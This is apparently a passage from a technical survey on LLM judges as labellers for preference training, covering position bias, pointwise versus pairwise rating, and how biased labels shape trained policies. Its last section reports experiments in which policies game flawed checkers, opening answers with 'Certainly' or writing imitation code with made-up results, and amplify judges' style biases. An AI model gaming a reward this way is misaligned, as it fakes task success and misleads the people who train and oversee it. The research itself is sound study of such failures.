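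Suppose a judge compares the true and false answers about the Great Wall. It gives the true answer a probability of 0.9 when that answer comes first and 0.4 when it comes second. The label then depends on how the developer handles the order.

| Method | Label for the true answer | Judge calls |
|---|---|---|
| Always show the true answer first | 0.90 | 1 |
| Always show the false answer first | 0.40 | 1 |
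| Average the two probabilities | 0.65 | 2 |
| Average the two verdicts (win = 1, loss = 0) | 0.50 | 2 |
| Discard inconsistent pairs | No label | 2 |
| Choose the order at random | 0.90 or 0.40 | 1 |
| Train the judge on both orders | About 0.71, if training works perfectly | 1, plus the training |

Lee and colleagues average the probabilities from the two orders. If the bias is a fixed bonus b for the answer shown first, the answer the judge would prefer without the bonus always gets the higher average. Let d be one answer's lead over the other without the bonus, and σ the function from the Bradley–Terry formula. That answer gets σ(d + b) when it comes first and σ(d − b) when it comes second, and the average of the two is above ½ exactly when d is above zero.

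The average is still too close to ½. The values 0.9 and 0.4 correspond to d = 0.90 and b = 1.30. Without the bonus, the label would be σ(0.90) = 0.71 instead of 0.65. Averaging the log-odds instead of the probabilities would recover 0.71. With a very strong bias, the average loses nearly all the information. If b were 5, the two probabilities would be about 0.997 and 0.016, and their average would be 0.51.

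The main drawback of judging each pair in both orders is that it doubles the number of judge calls. The increase is modest for a fixed dataset but adds up when the judge runs throughout training. For reinforcement learning, Xu, Liu and colleagues compare each sampled response with a reference response in both orders and average the verdicts, so the reward is 0, ½ or 1. If the verdict changes with the order, the response gets ½, as in a tie, even if the judge's probabilities favoured one answer overall.

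For direct preference optimization, Xu, Liu and colleagues discard pairs whose verdict changes with the order. This also takes two calls per pair, and it would have removed 18% of the pairs with PaLM 2 L as the judge and 56% with PaLM 2 XS. The lost pairs are mostly the ones that were close for the judge, so the remaining data has a larger share of easy comparisons.

Consistency doesn't guarantee that a label is right. A judge that answers at random picks the same answer in both orders for half of the pairs, and the labels that pass the filter are still random. A judge that wrongly treats the Wall as visible from the Moon will pick the false answer in both orders, so its label will pass too.

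Shuffling the answers into a random order needs only one call. The label in the example is then 0.90 or 0.40 with equal probability, so it averages 0.65 but favours the false answer half of the time. Over a large dataset, shuffling turns a systematic bias into noise. It matters most when an answer's position would otherwise reveal its source, for example if the policy's response always came first and another model's always second.

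Shuffling is also practical for longer lists. Five answers have 120 possible orders, so Sana and colleagues drew a random order for each call. For lists of three answers, Shi and colleagues used three orders so that each answer appeared once in every position.

**Training the judge.** A developer can also try to train the bias out of the judge, as NVIDIA did when it trained the judge for Nemotron 3 Nano on each pair in both orders. This requires labelled pairs and a training run, but afterwards each label needs only one call. The 0.71 in the table assumes that training removes the bonus b and leaves d unchanged. In practice it will change both, and a judge that picks the same answer in both orders may still be wrong.

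Randomizing the order of the answers during training discourages position bias only indirectly. A judge that always picks the first answer is still right half of the time, so it receives half of the maximum reward. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes a stricter approach that rewards the judge for consistent verdicts across both orders as well as for correct ones. If the judge receives a reward only when it is right in both orders, a judge that always picks the first answer receives nothing, and one that guesses at random receives a quarter of the maximum on average.

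## Answers rated one at a time or in pairs

A developer who needs a preference between two answers can show a judge both and ask which is better (pairwise rating), or have the judge score each answer alone and compare the scores (pointwise rating). With pointwise rating, if the true answer about the Great Wall gets 6 out of 7 and the false one gets 2, the true answer wins. If both get 5, the scores show no preference, and the developer has to drop the pair, count half a win for each answer, or toss a coin.

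Rating answers one at a time and comparing them in pairs can give different results even if the judge weighs the answers in the same way both times. Suppose the judge would score two answers 5.4 and 4.6 if the scale allowed decimals. On a whole-number scale both get 5, while a direct comparison favours the first. Scores also vary between runs, and the difference between two independent, equally noisy scores has twice the variance of either one. The format can also change the judgement itself if seeing the second answer changes what the judge attends to. For example, a cautious answer that would score well alone may look weak next to a confident one.

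### How often scores and choices disagree

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, measured how often scores for individual responses disagree with choices between pairs. GPT-3.5-Turbo, then a common source of AI labels, scored responses from Alpaca-7B, an early chat model, on a scale of 1 to 7 and also chose between pairs of them. Human annotators did the same for 500 pairs. The scores and choices disagreed in 58% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's comparisons and 59.4% of the humans'.

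| Result of the two methods | GPT-3.5-Turbo, 42,000 comparisons | Humans, 500 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Same winner | 14.3% | 27.3% |
| Equal both times | 27.7% | 13.3% |
| Equal with one method, a winner with the other | 49.1% | 45.0% |
| Opposite winners | 8.9% | 14.2% |

In most of the disagreements, one method produced a tie and the other a winner. Opposite winners were much rarer, but when both methods produced a winner, the winners differed in 38% of GPT-3.5's cases and 34% of the humans'. GPT-3.5's two sets of verdicts agreed 42% of the time, compared with 38% expected from random verdicts in the same proportions.

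Factors other than the protocol also affect these figures. Different people gave the scores and made the choices, so the human figure includes ordinary disagreement between people. GPT-3.5's comparison prompt offered only two options, and the researchers recorded "equal" when its choice changed with the order of the responses. That happened in 47.1% of pairs, close to the 50% expected if it chose at random. GPT-4 is a much stronger judge, but its disagreement rate was still 50% in a smaller test.

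In another test, Bansal and colleagues collected a score from 1 to 7 for each of two responses shown together. The scale was the same as for single responses, so only the presence of the other response differed. The preferences implied by these scores disagreed with those implied by the single-response scores in 58% of 500 comparisons. The researchers suggest that raters focus on different qualities when they see a pair. However, they didn't collect the single-response scores a second time as a baseline, and a tie that becomes a one-point lead counts as much as a reversal, so the effect of seeing the other response could be much smaller than 58%.

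The protocol also affected which trained system looked better. The researchers trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's choices and another on its scores, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses. When humans compared these picks with a reference model's answers in pairs, the choice-trained reward model raised the win rate by 11.2 points and the score-trained one by 5.3. When humans scored the answers one at a time, the choice-trained model's gain was 4.3 points and the score-trained model's was 5.0.

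### Noise and ties in single scores

Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, had 12 open judges score responses to 5,000 prompts, rating each response ten times at a temperature of 0.7. Even for the most consistent judges, at least one rating in five differed from the response's most frequent score, and for the least consistent, at least half did.

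The scores were also bunched near the top of the ten-point scale. Each prompt came with a chosen and a rejected response, and some judges gave even the rejected responses an average between 7 and 8. When scores are this close together, a one-point shift between runs can easily erase or reverse one response's lead over the other.

The researchers report how often the chosen response scored higher and how often it scored at least as high. The difference between these figures is the share of ties, which readers can use to compare the five-point and ten-point scales.

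| Judge | Scale | Chosen response higher | Tied | Rejected response higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 1–5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1–10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |

The longer scale reduced ties for both judges. Llama's correct verdicts rose by 11.1 points and its wrong ones by 4.3, so most of its new verdicts were correct. InternLM's correct verdicts rose by 17.4 points and its wrong ones by 17.8, about what random guessing would produce, which suggests that a finer scale helps only if the judge can tell the responses apart.

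Girrbach and colleagues recommend the probability-weighted average score that Lee and colleagues used for direct RLAIF. On ten sets of pairs, Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, had an average accuracy of 74% with ordinary ten-point scores (ties broken at random) and 80% with the weighted average. Qwen3 14B's accuracy fell from 74% to 64% with the weighted average, so a developer should test the method on the judge they plan to use.

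### An attractive tone for the weaker answer

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested whether an irrelevant but appealing feature sways a judge more in one protocol than in the other. They chose three features that earlier studies had linked to biased ratings: an assertive tone, long and complicated wording, and flattery.

For each pair of responses from MT-Bench, the researchers first recorded which one the judge preferred. OpenAI's o3-mini then rewrote the losing response to add one of the features, with instructions to leave facts, figures and mistakes unchanged. In one example, a wrong answer of 15 passengers became "It is indisputable that 15 people boarded the bus". The winning response and the judge stayed the same. A preference counted as flipped if the rewritten response won. For pairwise verdicts, the researchers combined the judge's probabilities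 from both orders of the responses to reduce position bias.

They also built pairs of responses that should tie. Both responses in a pair followed the same three formatting rules, which a program could check, but one had an added feature. They told the judge to consider only the formatting rules, and the pairwise prompt allowed a tie.

| Judge | Flips, single scores | Flips, pairs | Ties on equal responses, single scores | Ties on equal responses, pairs |
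|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.3% | 32.8% | 84.6% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.8% | 37.8% | 93.2% | 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 10.2% | 38.0% | 86.5% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 8.9% | 32.3% | 88.0% | 7.3% |

Preferences flipped in about 35% of cases when judges compared answers in pairs and in 9% when they scored each answer separately. The three features had nearly the same effect, and larger judges did no better than small ones.

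Some of the flips could be reasonable. o3-mini is a much stronger writer than several of the models whose responses it edited, and a rewrite may improve clarity along with tone. A neutral rewrite would have controlled for this. Also, some of the pairs meant to be equal are not. In the paper's example, one rule forbids the words "yes" and "no", but the assertive version contains "no" twice. Neither problem explains the difference between the protocols, because both protocols used the same rewritten responses.

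Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, had already found a similar weakness in pairwise rating, along with an advantage. They used 319 deceptive pairs, in which one response follows the instruction and the other doesn't but looks better, and 358 ordinary chat pairs from RewardBench. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts.

| Judge | Deceptive, single scores | Deceptive, pairs | Ordinary, single scores | Ordinary, pairs |
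|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 52.4 | 36.1 | 75.7 | 88.0 |
| GPT-4 | 82.8 | 77.7 | 88.6 | 95.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 78.1 | 68.0 | 91.9 | 96.1 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 85.9 | 90.2 | 93.9 |

Every judge did better on the deceptive pairs when scoring answers one at a time, and better on the ordinary pairs when comparing them directly. On the deceptive pairs, the gap between the two methods shrank from 16 points for GPT-3.5 to 2 points, or about six pairs, for GPT-4o. Tripathi and colleagues tested no GPT models and no judge newer than 2024, so their 35% may be too high for current judges.

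Jeong and colleagues also read GPT-3.5's explanations for 100 wrong pairwise verdicts. In 64 of them, the judge correctly described the flaw in the response it chose but gave that flaw too little weight in the comparison.

### Robust scores or a coarse scale

A low flip rate can mean that a judge ignores tone or that the scale is too coarse to show the effect. Suppose an assertive tone adds half a point to a judge's assessment of the weaker answer in both protocols. In a direct comparison, that answer now wins if it trailed by less than half a point. When scores are rounded to whole numbers, its score rises by at most one point, which can turn a loss into a tie but not a win. If the stronger answers' leads are spread evenly between 0 and 1.5 points, the same bias flips a third of the pairwise verdicts and none of the score-based ones.

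Something like this probably lowered the 9%. Tripathi and colleagues describe their scores as probability-weighted averages, which should almost never be exactly equal, yet 85% to 93% of the scores for equal responses were identical. Either the researchers rounded the averages or the judges put nearly all the probability on one number. A tie is the right verdict on equal responses, so this test can't distinguish a judge that ignores tone from one whose scores rarely differ.

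Scoring responses one at a time can produce ties that hide differences the same judge can detect in a direct comparison. In Landesberg's (2026) *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, GPT-5 scored responses from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 of those values. Across 7,000 pairs, single scores tied 59.8% of the time, compared with 3.9% for direct comparisons. The dataset's reference scores favoured one response in 3,662 of the pairs with tied single scores, and direct comparison picked that response 78.5% of the time. Its accuracy was 66.3% when the reference scores were close and 94.1% when they were far apart.

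Other ties are correct, and forcing a choice then creates a preference from a very small difference. In Yagubyan's deliberately close pairs, GPT-4o-mini's average scores for the two responses differed by only 0.19 points out of ten. When the scores for a question were nearly equal, the pairwise winner often changed between runs. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that the comparisons that cause most of the measured inconsistency are often the least important for recovering a ranking.

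Coarse scales don't explain the whole advantage of single scores, though. Jeong and colleagues used fractional scores for the deceptive pairs, so ties had little influence, and single scores still did better. Tripathi and colleagues also compared a response that followed all the formatting rules with one that broke some of them. Making the rule-breaking response assertive sharply reduced pairwise accuracy when that response broke one or two rules, but barely changed the accuracy of single scores. The scale was therefore fine enough to reflect a broken rule, and the assertive tone didn't cancel the penalty.

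The 9% probably reflects both real resistance to tone and the scale's insensitivity. To separate the two, a researcher could keep the fractional scores, report how much each feature changes the gap between the responses, and count wins that become ties as well as wins that become losses.

### Contradictions and a proposed repair

In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to make a judge's scores for single answers agree with its comparisons of pairs. They counted a conflict when the two methods named different winners, or when only one gave a tie. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge and a five-point scale, the methods conflicted on 23.32% of pairs.

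Their fix has the judge score on a 100-point scale, takes the probability-weighted average, and converts it back to a five-point scale. This lowered the conflict rate to 14.89%. For GPT-4o, the rate fell from 27.95% to 22.60%.

Part of this improvement may come from how a conflict is defined. When a comparison has a winner, tied scores always count as a conflict, but breaking the tie at random would produce a conflict only half the time. Removing ties can therefore lower the conflict rate even if the new distinctions are meaningless. Some separate evidence suggests that the scores improved slightly. For Llama 3.1 70B, the new score was closer than the old one to the human-checked reference in 51.8% of cases on the five-point scale and 54.5% on the 100-point scale. For the 3-billion-parameter Llama, however, the new score was closer in only 45.4% of cases on the five-point scale, so the old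 scores were better.

Wang and colleagues also used the new scores as labels for direct preference optimization. For a Llama model, the win rate, adjusted for answer length, was 20.5% with the new labels and 19.1% with five-point labels. For a Qwen model, the rates were 18.5% and 16.8%. The test had 805 questions, so these gains are little more than one standard error. The paper's text reports a 16.21-point gain for Llama over the five-point labels, but its table shows that this is the unadjusted gain over the model before preference training.

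Pairwise verdicts can also contradict one another, as when a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, whereas numerical scores always put the answers in a consistent order. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, Wang and colleagues found such a cycle, or a similar contradiction involving ties, in 15.22% of sets of five answers. This fell to 4.40% when they added up the probability of each result (win, loss or tie) over both orders of the two answers and took the most probable one. A reward model that gives each answer one score can't reproduce a cycle, so the labels in a cycle give it conflicting training signals.

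### Choosing a protocol

Scoring responses one at a time gives a developer fewer preferences than comparing them in pairs, because some scores tie, but those preferences can be more reliable. *PersEvalBench* (2026) tests whether responses use a user's history appropriately. Five judges rated 403 pairs in which one response was correct and the other contained a known type of error. On a five-point scale, the correct response scored higher in 63.0% of pairs, tied in 35.9% and scored lower in 1.1%. When the judges compared the responses directly, they chose the correct one 89.0% of the time, and they chose the same response in both presentation orders for 90.5% of pairs.

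| Method | Pairs kept | Wrong labels among them |
|---|---|---|
| Single scores, dropping ties | 64.1% | 1.7% |
| Direct comparison, dropping pairs whose verdict changes with order | 90.5% | 6.9% |

These shares of wrong labels follow from the reported rates. Dropping ties suits a developer with plenty of data and a criterion the judge can check in each answer separately, such as whether it follows a formatting rule. The remaining pairs will be mostly easy ones. Single scores also require fewer calls for large groups. Scoring 16 answers takes 16 calls, while comparing every pair in both orders takes 240.

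Direct comparison is more useful when the answers are ordinary, similar in quality and free of deliberate distractions, or when the developer needs a winner for nearly every pair. In Landesberg's matched pairs, scoring each answer separately achieved 21.1% of the possible improvement over a random choice, and direct comparison achieved 61.2%. Including 500 easy pairs raised both figures. With four candidates and a limit on tokens, comparing all pairs did worse than scoring each answer separately.

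Ranking whole models is a different task, because errors on individual answers can average out. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, calculated how reliable a ranking by one judge can become as the number of questions grows:

maximum reliability = V / (V + J),

where V is the variance between the models' true averages and J is the variance caused by judges favouring different models. More questions don't reduce J. The maximum was 0.986 for direct comparison in both orders and 0.60 to 0.79 for single scores with nine judges. With six current judges, the range for single scores was 0.80 to 0.93, so much of the gap came from including weak or older judges. The wording of the scoring prompt also mattered. On MT-Bench questions, replacing a general five-point prompt with the benchmark's own ten-point prompt and reference answers raised the maximum from 0.62 to 0.80.

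Jeong and colleagues tried to combine the strengths of both protocols by having the judge analyse each answer alone and then compare the two with both analyses in view. On the deceptive pairs, this raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 36.1% to 54.2% and GPT-4o's from 85.9% to 86.2%. On MT-Bench, it left GPT-4o's accuracy almost unchanged and lowered GPT-4's from 67.9% to 65.3%. The extra analyses take more computation, but a developer can reuse each answer's analysis in every comparison that includes that answer.

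## What training does with labels that depend on format

A change of format affects the trained policy mainly when it raises the judge's scores for some responses to a prompt more than for others. A small uneven shift can therefore alter what the policy learns, even though a much larger shift can have no effect if it is the same for every response.

### The part of a shift that cancels

Write the score of response y to prompt x in format f as

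s(x, y, f) = q(x, y) + c(x, f) + d(x, y, f).

Here q is the quality the developer wants to measure. The offset c is what the format adds to every response to the prompt. The interaction d is what the format adds to, or takes from, one response in particular. When a judge scores two responses in the same format, the difference between their scores is

q(x, y₁) − q(x, y₂) + d(x, y₁, f) − d(x, y₂, f).

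A format change that raises two answers' scores equally leaves the difference between them unchanged. Suppose a judge scores the true answer about the Great Wall 6 out of 10 and the false one 2 when both are chat turns. If quoting the answers raises both scores by 1, the true answer still leads by 4. If quoting raises the true answer's score by 1 and the false one's by 3, the lead shrinks to 2.

Most training methods use only differences between responses to the same prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula does so by construction. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, the policy writes several responses to each prompt. As Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, describe it, the algorithm converts the reward rᵢ of each response into an advantage,

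Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. A positive advantage makes a response more likely. An offset raises rᵢ and μ by the same amount, so the advantage stays the same. Dividing by σ also cancels a uniform stretch. If a format halves every difference between scores, the advantages don't change, as long as the scores contain no noise.

An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network to predict the reward and compares each result with that prediction. PPO cancels an offset only to the extent that this network learns to predict it. Xu, Zuo and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* that rewards on different scales for different prompts can make this kind of training unstable.

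### When the offset matters too

An offset no longer cancels if the responses to one prompt are scored in different formats. Suppose that, as chat turns, the true answer would score 5 and the false one 4. If the judge sees only the false answer as a quoted claim, and quoting adds 2 points, the false answer scores 6 and wins. A developer could cause this by merging scores from two labelling runs that used different judge prompts.

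Pass marks are another exception. If three answers score 5, 6 and 8 and the pass mark is 7, only the last one passes. A lenient format that adds 2 points lets all three pass, so they all get the same reward and the group gives GRPO no training signal.

Egashira and colleagues produced a similar stall without changing the format. They trained models on sums of decimal numbers with a checker that also accepted wrong answers close to the right one. By about step 50 of training, the checker was accepting nearly all wrong answers, so almost every response got the full reward. Accuracy then levelled off below the level models reached with an accurate checker.

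A scale's upper limit causes a milder version of the problem. After a rise of 2 points, answers that deserve 8 and 9 out of 10 both get 10. Any remaining differences can then have an outsized effect, because GRPO divides by σ. If three responses get the same reward and a fourth gets less, the advantages are about 0.58 for each of the three and −1.73 for the fourth, whether the gap is 5 points or 0.05.

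*EFRame* (2025) describes a problem with rewards that combine correctness with side signals such as length. When the responses in a group are all right or all wrong, their advantages depend mostly on length, so training can reward a wrong response for being short. Format could have a similar effect if it changes the scores of some responses even slightly more than others.

### How a small gap in reward changes a policy

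Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, π_ref, which is typically the model as it was before this stage. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The policy that maximises average reward minus this penalty is

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dividing this formula for one response by the same formula for another gives

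π(y₁ | x) / π(y₂ | x) = [π_ref(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x)] × exp((r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)) / β).

An offset multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, so it again cancels from their ratio, but an interaction changes the ratio. If the format gives y₁ an unearned reward advantage of 0.2 over y₂ and β is 0.1, the odds of y₁ over y₂ increase by a factor of exp(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4.

Suppose the reference policy gives the false answer about the Wall 10% of the time and the true one 90%, and the judge would score the two equally if not for their format. If the format gives the false answer a lead of 0.2, its share rises to 45%. With β = 0.04, the factor is about 148 and the share rises to 94%. If the judge had instead favoured the true answer by 0.2 on its merits, the format would cancel that lead, and the policy would still give the false answer 10% of the time.

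A small change in the labels is enough to produce a lead of 0.2. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, two responses that deserve an even split differ by that much if the labels favor one of them 55% to 45%.

The formula describes the result of perfect optimisation, which a real training run may never reach. The figure of 0.2 also depends on the reward's scale for its meaning, since it is a large step on a scale from 0 to 1 and a small one on a scale from 1 to 10. The formula is more useful for showing how sensitive a policy can be than for predicting how often it will give a false answer.

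### A judge that sometimes goes by position

A pairwise prompt always shows its two responses in different formats, because one has to come first. A hypothetical judge picks the first response regardless of content in 18% of pairs, about as often as Lee and colleagues' largest judge stuck to one position. In the other 82%, it prefers answer A to answer B with probability 0.7.

| Position of A | Calculation | A wins | Reward gap learned from the labels |
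|---|---|---|---|
| No position bias | 0.7 | 70.0% | 0.85 |
| Always first | 0.18 + 0.82 × 0.7 | 75.4% | 1.12 |
| Always second | 0.82 × 0.7 | 57.4% | 0.30 |
| Random | Average of the two | 66.4% | 0.68 |

The last column is the difference in score that a Bradley–Terry reward model would learn from a large number of such labels.

Random order weakens the signal. If the slot decides a share k of the verdicts, and the judge otherwise prefers A with probability p, then A wins a share

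½ + (1 − k)(p − ½)

of the comparisons. A's lead over an even split shrinks by the factor 1 − k but never changes sign. In the example, the developer would need nearly 60% more labels to be equally sure that A is ahead.

Always showing the responses in the same order biases the training signal, and collecting more labels doesn't remove the bias. The bias can even reverse a preference. If the judge favoured response A 60% of the time based on content alone, but A always came second, A would win only 49.2% of the comparisons.

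This happens only if the slot correlates with some property of the responses. A developer who samples two responses from the same policy and always puts the first sample in the first slot has in effect randomized the order, because neither sample tends to be better. But if the first slot always holds the response from a larger model, the reward model will learn to overvalue whatever distinguishes that model's writing.

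### A fixed opponent and a flattened reward

Some recipes, such as the Nemotron 3.5 recipe, compare each of the policy's responses with one fixed response. If the policy's response always comes first, every response gets the same position bonus, so their ranking doesn't change. However, the reward is often the probability of winning, which changes little once it is near 0 or 1, so the bonus can still change how far apart the rewards are.

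The table shows the rewards for two responses, one better than the fixed opponent by 1 unit of log-odds and one equal to it. The judge gives whichever answer comes first a bonus of 2 units.

| Slot of the policy's response | Reward, better response | Reward, equal response | Gap | Effect on the odds at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No position bias | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.23 | × 10.1 |
| Always first | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.07 | × 2.1 |
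| Always second | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.15 | × 4.5 |
| Both orders, averaged | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.11 | × 3.0 |

The better response stays ahead in every row, but the bias reduces its lead by a third to two thirds. GRPO's division by σ would restore the size of the lead, but it would also enlarge any noise in the rewards.

Xu, Zuo and colleagues, who work at ByteDance, average over both orders. Their judge answers yes or no to whether one response is better than the other, and the reward combines the probability of a favourable answer from each order. A response identical to its opponent then gets exactly 0.5. They also train the judge on each pair in both orders and add a penalty for inconsistent probabilities:

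(P(yes, y before y\*) − P(no, y\* before y))²,

where y is the policy's response and y\* its opponent. They keep this penalty's weight small, at 0.1, to leave some difference between the positions.

They regard the flattening of the reward as an advantage. Once the policy clearly beats its opponent on a prompt, it gains little reward from pushing further, so it has less incentive to exploit flaws in the judge. That argument holds when the response is ahead on merit, but a bonus for appearing first also flattens the reward when the response only equals its opponent and the policy still has plenty to learn.

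A judge's position bias can also change during training. The pairwise reward model in *Writing-Zero* (2025) favoured the second response at first. During its own reinforcement learning, the share of comparisons in which it preferred the second response settled near 50% on average, but still varied from batch to batch until the researchers gave position bias a separate weight in the training. A bias measured at one checkpoint may therefore not apply to labels from another.

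### Policies trained on position-biased labels

In *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained policies on labels from a judge they had altered to favour the first answer. They trained with direct preference optimization (DPO) and identity preference optimization (IPO).

DPO trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It starts from the formula for the best policy and solves it for the reward:

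r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

The last term is the same for both responses in a pair, so it cancels when this reward goes into the Bradley–Terry formula. For a preferred response y₊ and a rejected one y₋, the loss is

−log σ(β [log(π(y₊ | x) / π_ref(y₊ | x)) − log(π(y₋ | x) / π_ref(y₋ | x))]),

where σ is again the logistic function. Training lowers this loss by making the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one.

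IPO maximises the probability that the policy's response beats one from the reference policy, minus the KL penalty. It doesn't assume the Bradley–Terry formula. Xia and colleagues ran DPO offline, on a fixed set of pairs, but ran IPO online, where the judge kept comparing new responses from the policy with the reference policy's.

The task was for a language model with 125 million parameters to complete film reviews in a positive tone. One sentiment classifier provided the clean labels, which were treated as correct. A second classifier was the judge. Xia and colleagues made it pick the review in the first position whenever its estimates of the two reviews' probability of being positive differed by less than 0.5. With this rule, the judge agreed with the clean labels on 63.0% of pairs. By default, 20% of the training labels were clean and the rest came from the judge, so about 70% of all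 labels were correct.

**The correction.** The researchers had the biased judge label the clean pairs too, which shows how much its labels distort the loss. They then subtracted this distortion:

corrected loss = loss on the judge's pairs − (loss on clean pairs with the judge's labels − loss on clean pairs with clean labels).

They also weighted the clean pairs so they better represented the judge's pairs, which came from a different source. The correction for IPO works similarly but adjusts the estimated probability of winning. The table gives the policies' scores on the sentiment task.

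| Method | Mixed labels | Mixed labels, corrected | Clean labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, offline | 92.62% | 95.59% | 97.47% |
| IPO, online | 77.99% | 81.36% | 94.89% |

The correction recovers about 60% of the loss for DPO but only 20% for IPO. A variant of the corrected IPO that counts the clean labels twice scored 95.49%, slightly more than training on clean labels alone. But Xia and colleagues point out that the variant also halves the effective strength of the KL penalty. The policy is then freer to move towards positive reviews, which may explain part of the gain.

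For DPO, both responses in each of the judge's pairs were independent samples from the same policy, so neither slot tended to hold the better review and the position rule acted as noise. DPO's loss of 4.85 points therefore comes mainly from missing information about close pairs, and doesn't show that a policy learned something false from the order. Some of the loss must also come from the judge's ordinary mistakes. Comparison with a policy trained on the same judge's labels without the added rule would have shown how much.

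IPO's comparison formula puts the policy's response first, but Xia and colleagues don't say whether the experiment used that order. If it did, the judge would have preferred the policy's review unless it was at least 0.5 less positive than the reference review. Nearly every reasonably positive review would have won, so the labels would have done little to improve the policy. This could explain why IPO lost 17 points and DPO only 5, but the two methods differ in other ways, and the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of order.

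The correction also depends on the judge making similar errors on both sets of pairs. Xia and colleagues built the clean pairs from reviews that differed clearly in sentiment, while the first-slot rule applies to reviews the judge finds similar. The rule may therefore have affected fewer of the clean pairs, causing the correction to underestimate the bias. The rule's effect would also be hidden if the better review always came first in the clean pairs, because the rule would then lead the judge to the right answer.

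The bias in this experiment is artificial and much stronger than the position bias measured in the best current judges. The results show that training on biased labels can reduce a policy's performance and that a modest number of clean labels can recover some of the loss. They don't show how much an ordinary judge's position bias would reduce performance.

In another of the paper's experiments, the judge favoured longer summaries and agreed with the clean labels about as often as the judge with position bias did (63.1%). DPO with mixed labels scored below DPO with clean labels, by 9.8 points according to one evaluator and 5.2 according to another. A larger loss than with position bias would make sense, because a policy can write longer summaries but can't put its response first. However, the comparison is only suggestive, because the tasks differ and the evaluators disagree so much.

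### Biases a policy can exploit

The best-documented case of label bias carrying over to a trained policy involves the style of the response. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on preference data from which they had removed every response with a list or bold type. They then added a few pairs in which only the preferred response had one of these features. To measure the bias, they tested each reward model on 200 pairs of responses that were identical except for that feature.

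Without the added pairs, the reward model preferred the version with a list 51.0% of the time and the version with bold type 57.5% of the time. When pairs favouring lists made up 0.7% of the data, it preferred the list version 77.5% of the time, and even at 0.14% it did so 71.5% of the time. When pairs favouring bold type made up 0.7% of the data, it preferred the bold version 88.0% of the time.

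Zhang and colleagues then used biased reward models to choose responses and train policies. They added more biased data for this, at least 1.4% in total, so the often-quoted figure of less than 1% applies to the reward models and not to the policies. In best-of-n selection with a reward model biased towards bold type and lists, the share of chosen responses with bold type rose from 42.8% to 51.9% as n increased, and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%.

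Training had a larger effect. The table shows how often a model used each feature before and after three kinds of training with the doubly biased reward model. In iterative DPO, the policy writes new responses in each of three rounds, and the reward model labels them.

| Model | Responses with bold type | Responses with lists |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0.4% | 27.0% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% |
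| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% |

Offline DPO and iterative DPO used the same number of prompts, so the larger increase in bias with iterative DPO isn't due to more data. After one round, with a third of the prompts, iterative DPO had already produced about as much bias as offline DPO did with all of them. When a policy keeps generating new responses during training, some can have features that the reward model scores highly, and further training can then make those features more common.

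The added pairs are not the only cause of these increases. In a related test, the reward model trained without them also made a policy use more lists and bold type. Two of the same researchers had helped build an earlier iterative DPO model, which used bold type in 41.5% of its responses even though it was trained with a different reward model and none of these added pairs. The experiment shows that training amplifies a reward model's preferences, but it doesn't show how much of the amplification came from the added data.

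Egashira and colleagues later ran a more tightly controlled test of what makes a labelling error harmful. They trained Qwen3 1.7B and OLMo 3 7B on the decimal sums with checkers that made known errors. Moderate levels of random error slowed learning but hardly changed the final accuracy. Errors that rewarded a particular word were worse. When the checker accepted every response containing "Certainly", the models learned to begin with that word and their accuracy stopped improving early. When the word was "python", they began writing imitation code with made-up results, and accuracy fell almost to zero.

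Which of these happened depended on whether the model could easily learn to trigger the checker's error, and whether doing so interfered with solving the problem. The checker's initial error rate didn't predict the outcome. One consistent error that the model could hardly exploit only slowed learning, much as random errors did. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such experiments, reaches the same conclusion about errors a policy can't turn into reward.

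Position bias is one of the less harmful errors as long as the order is random, because the policy doesn't control where its response appears. An interaction between format and content is more dangerous. If judges are more lenient towards confident falsehoods when they read them as quoted claims, the policy can learn to write more of them, even though it never sees the format. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes the related theoretical argument that when human raters' circumstances push their judgments in one direction, the reward model learns that bias as if it were a real preference.

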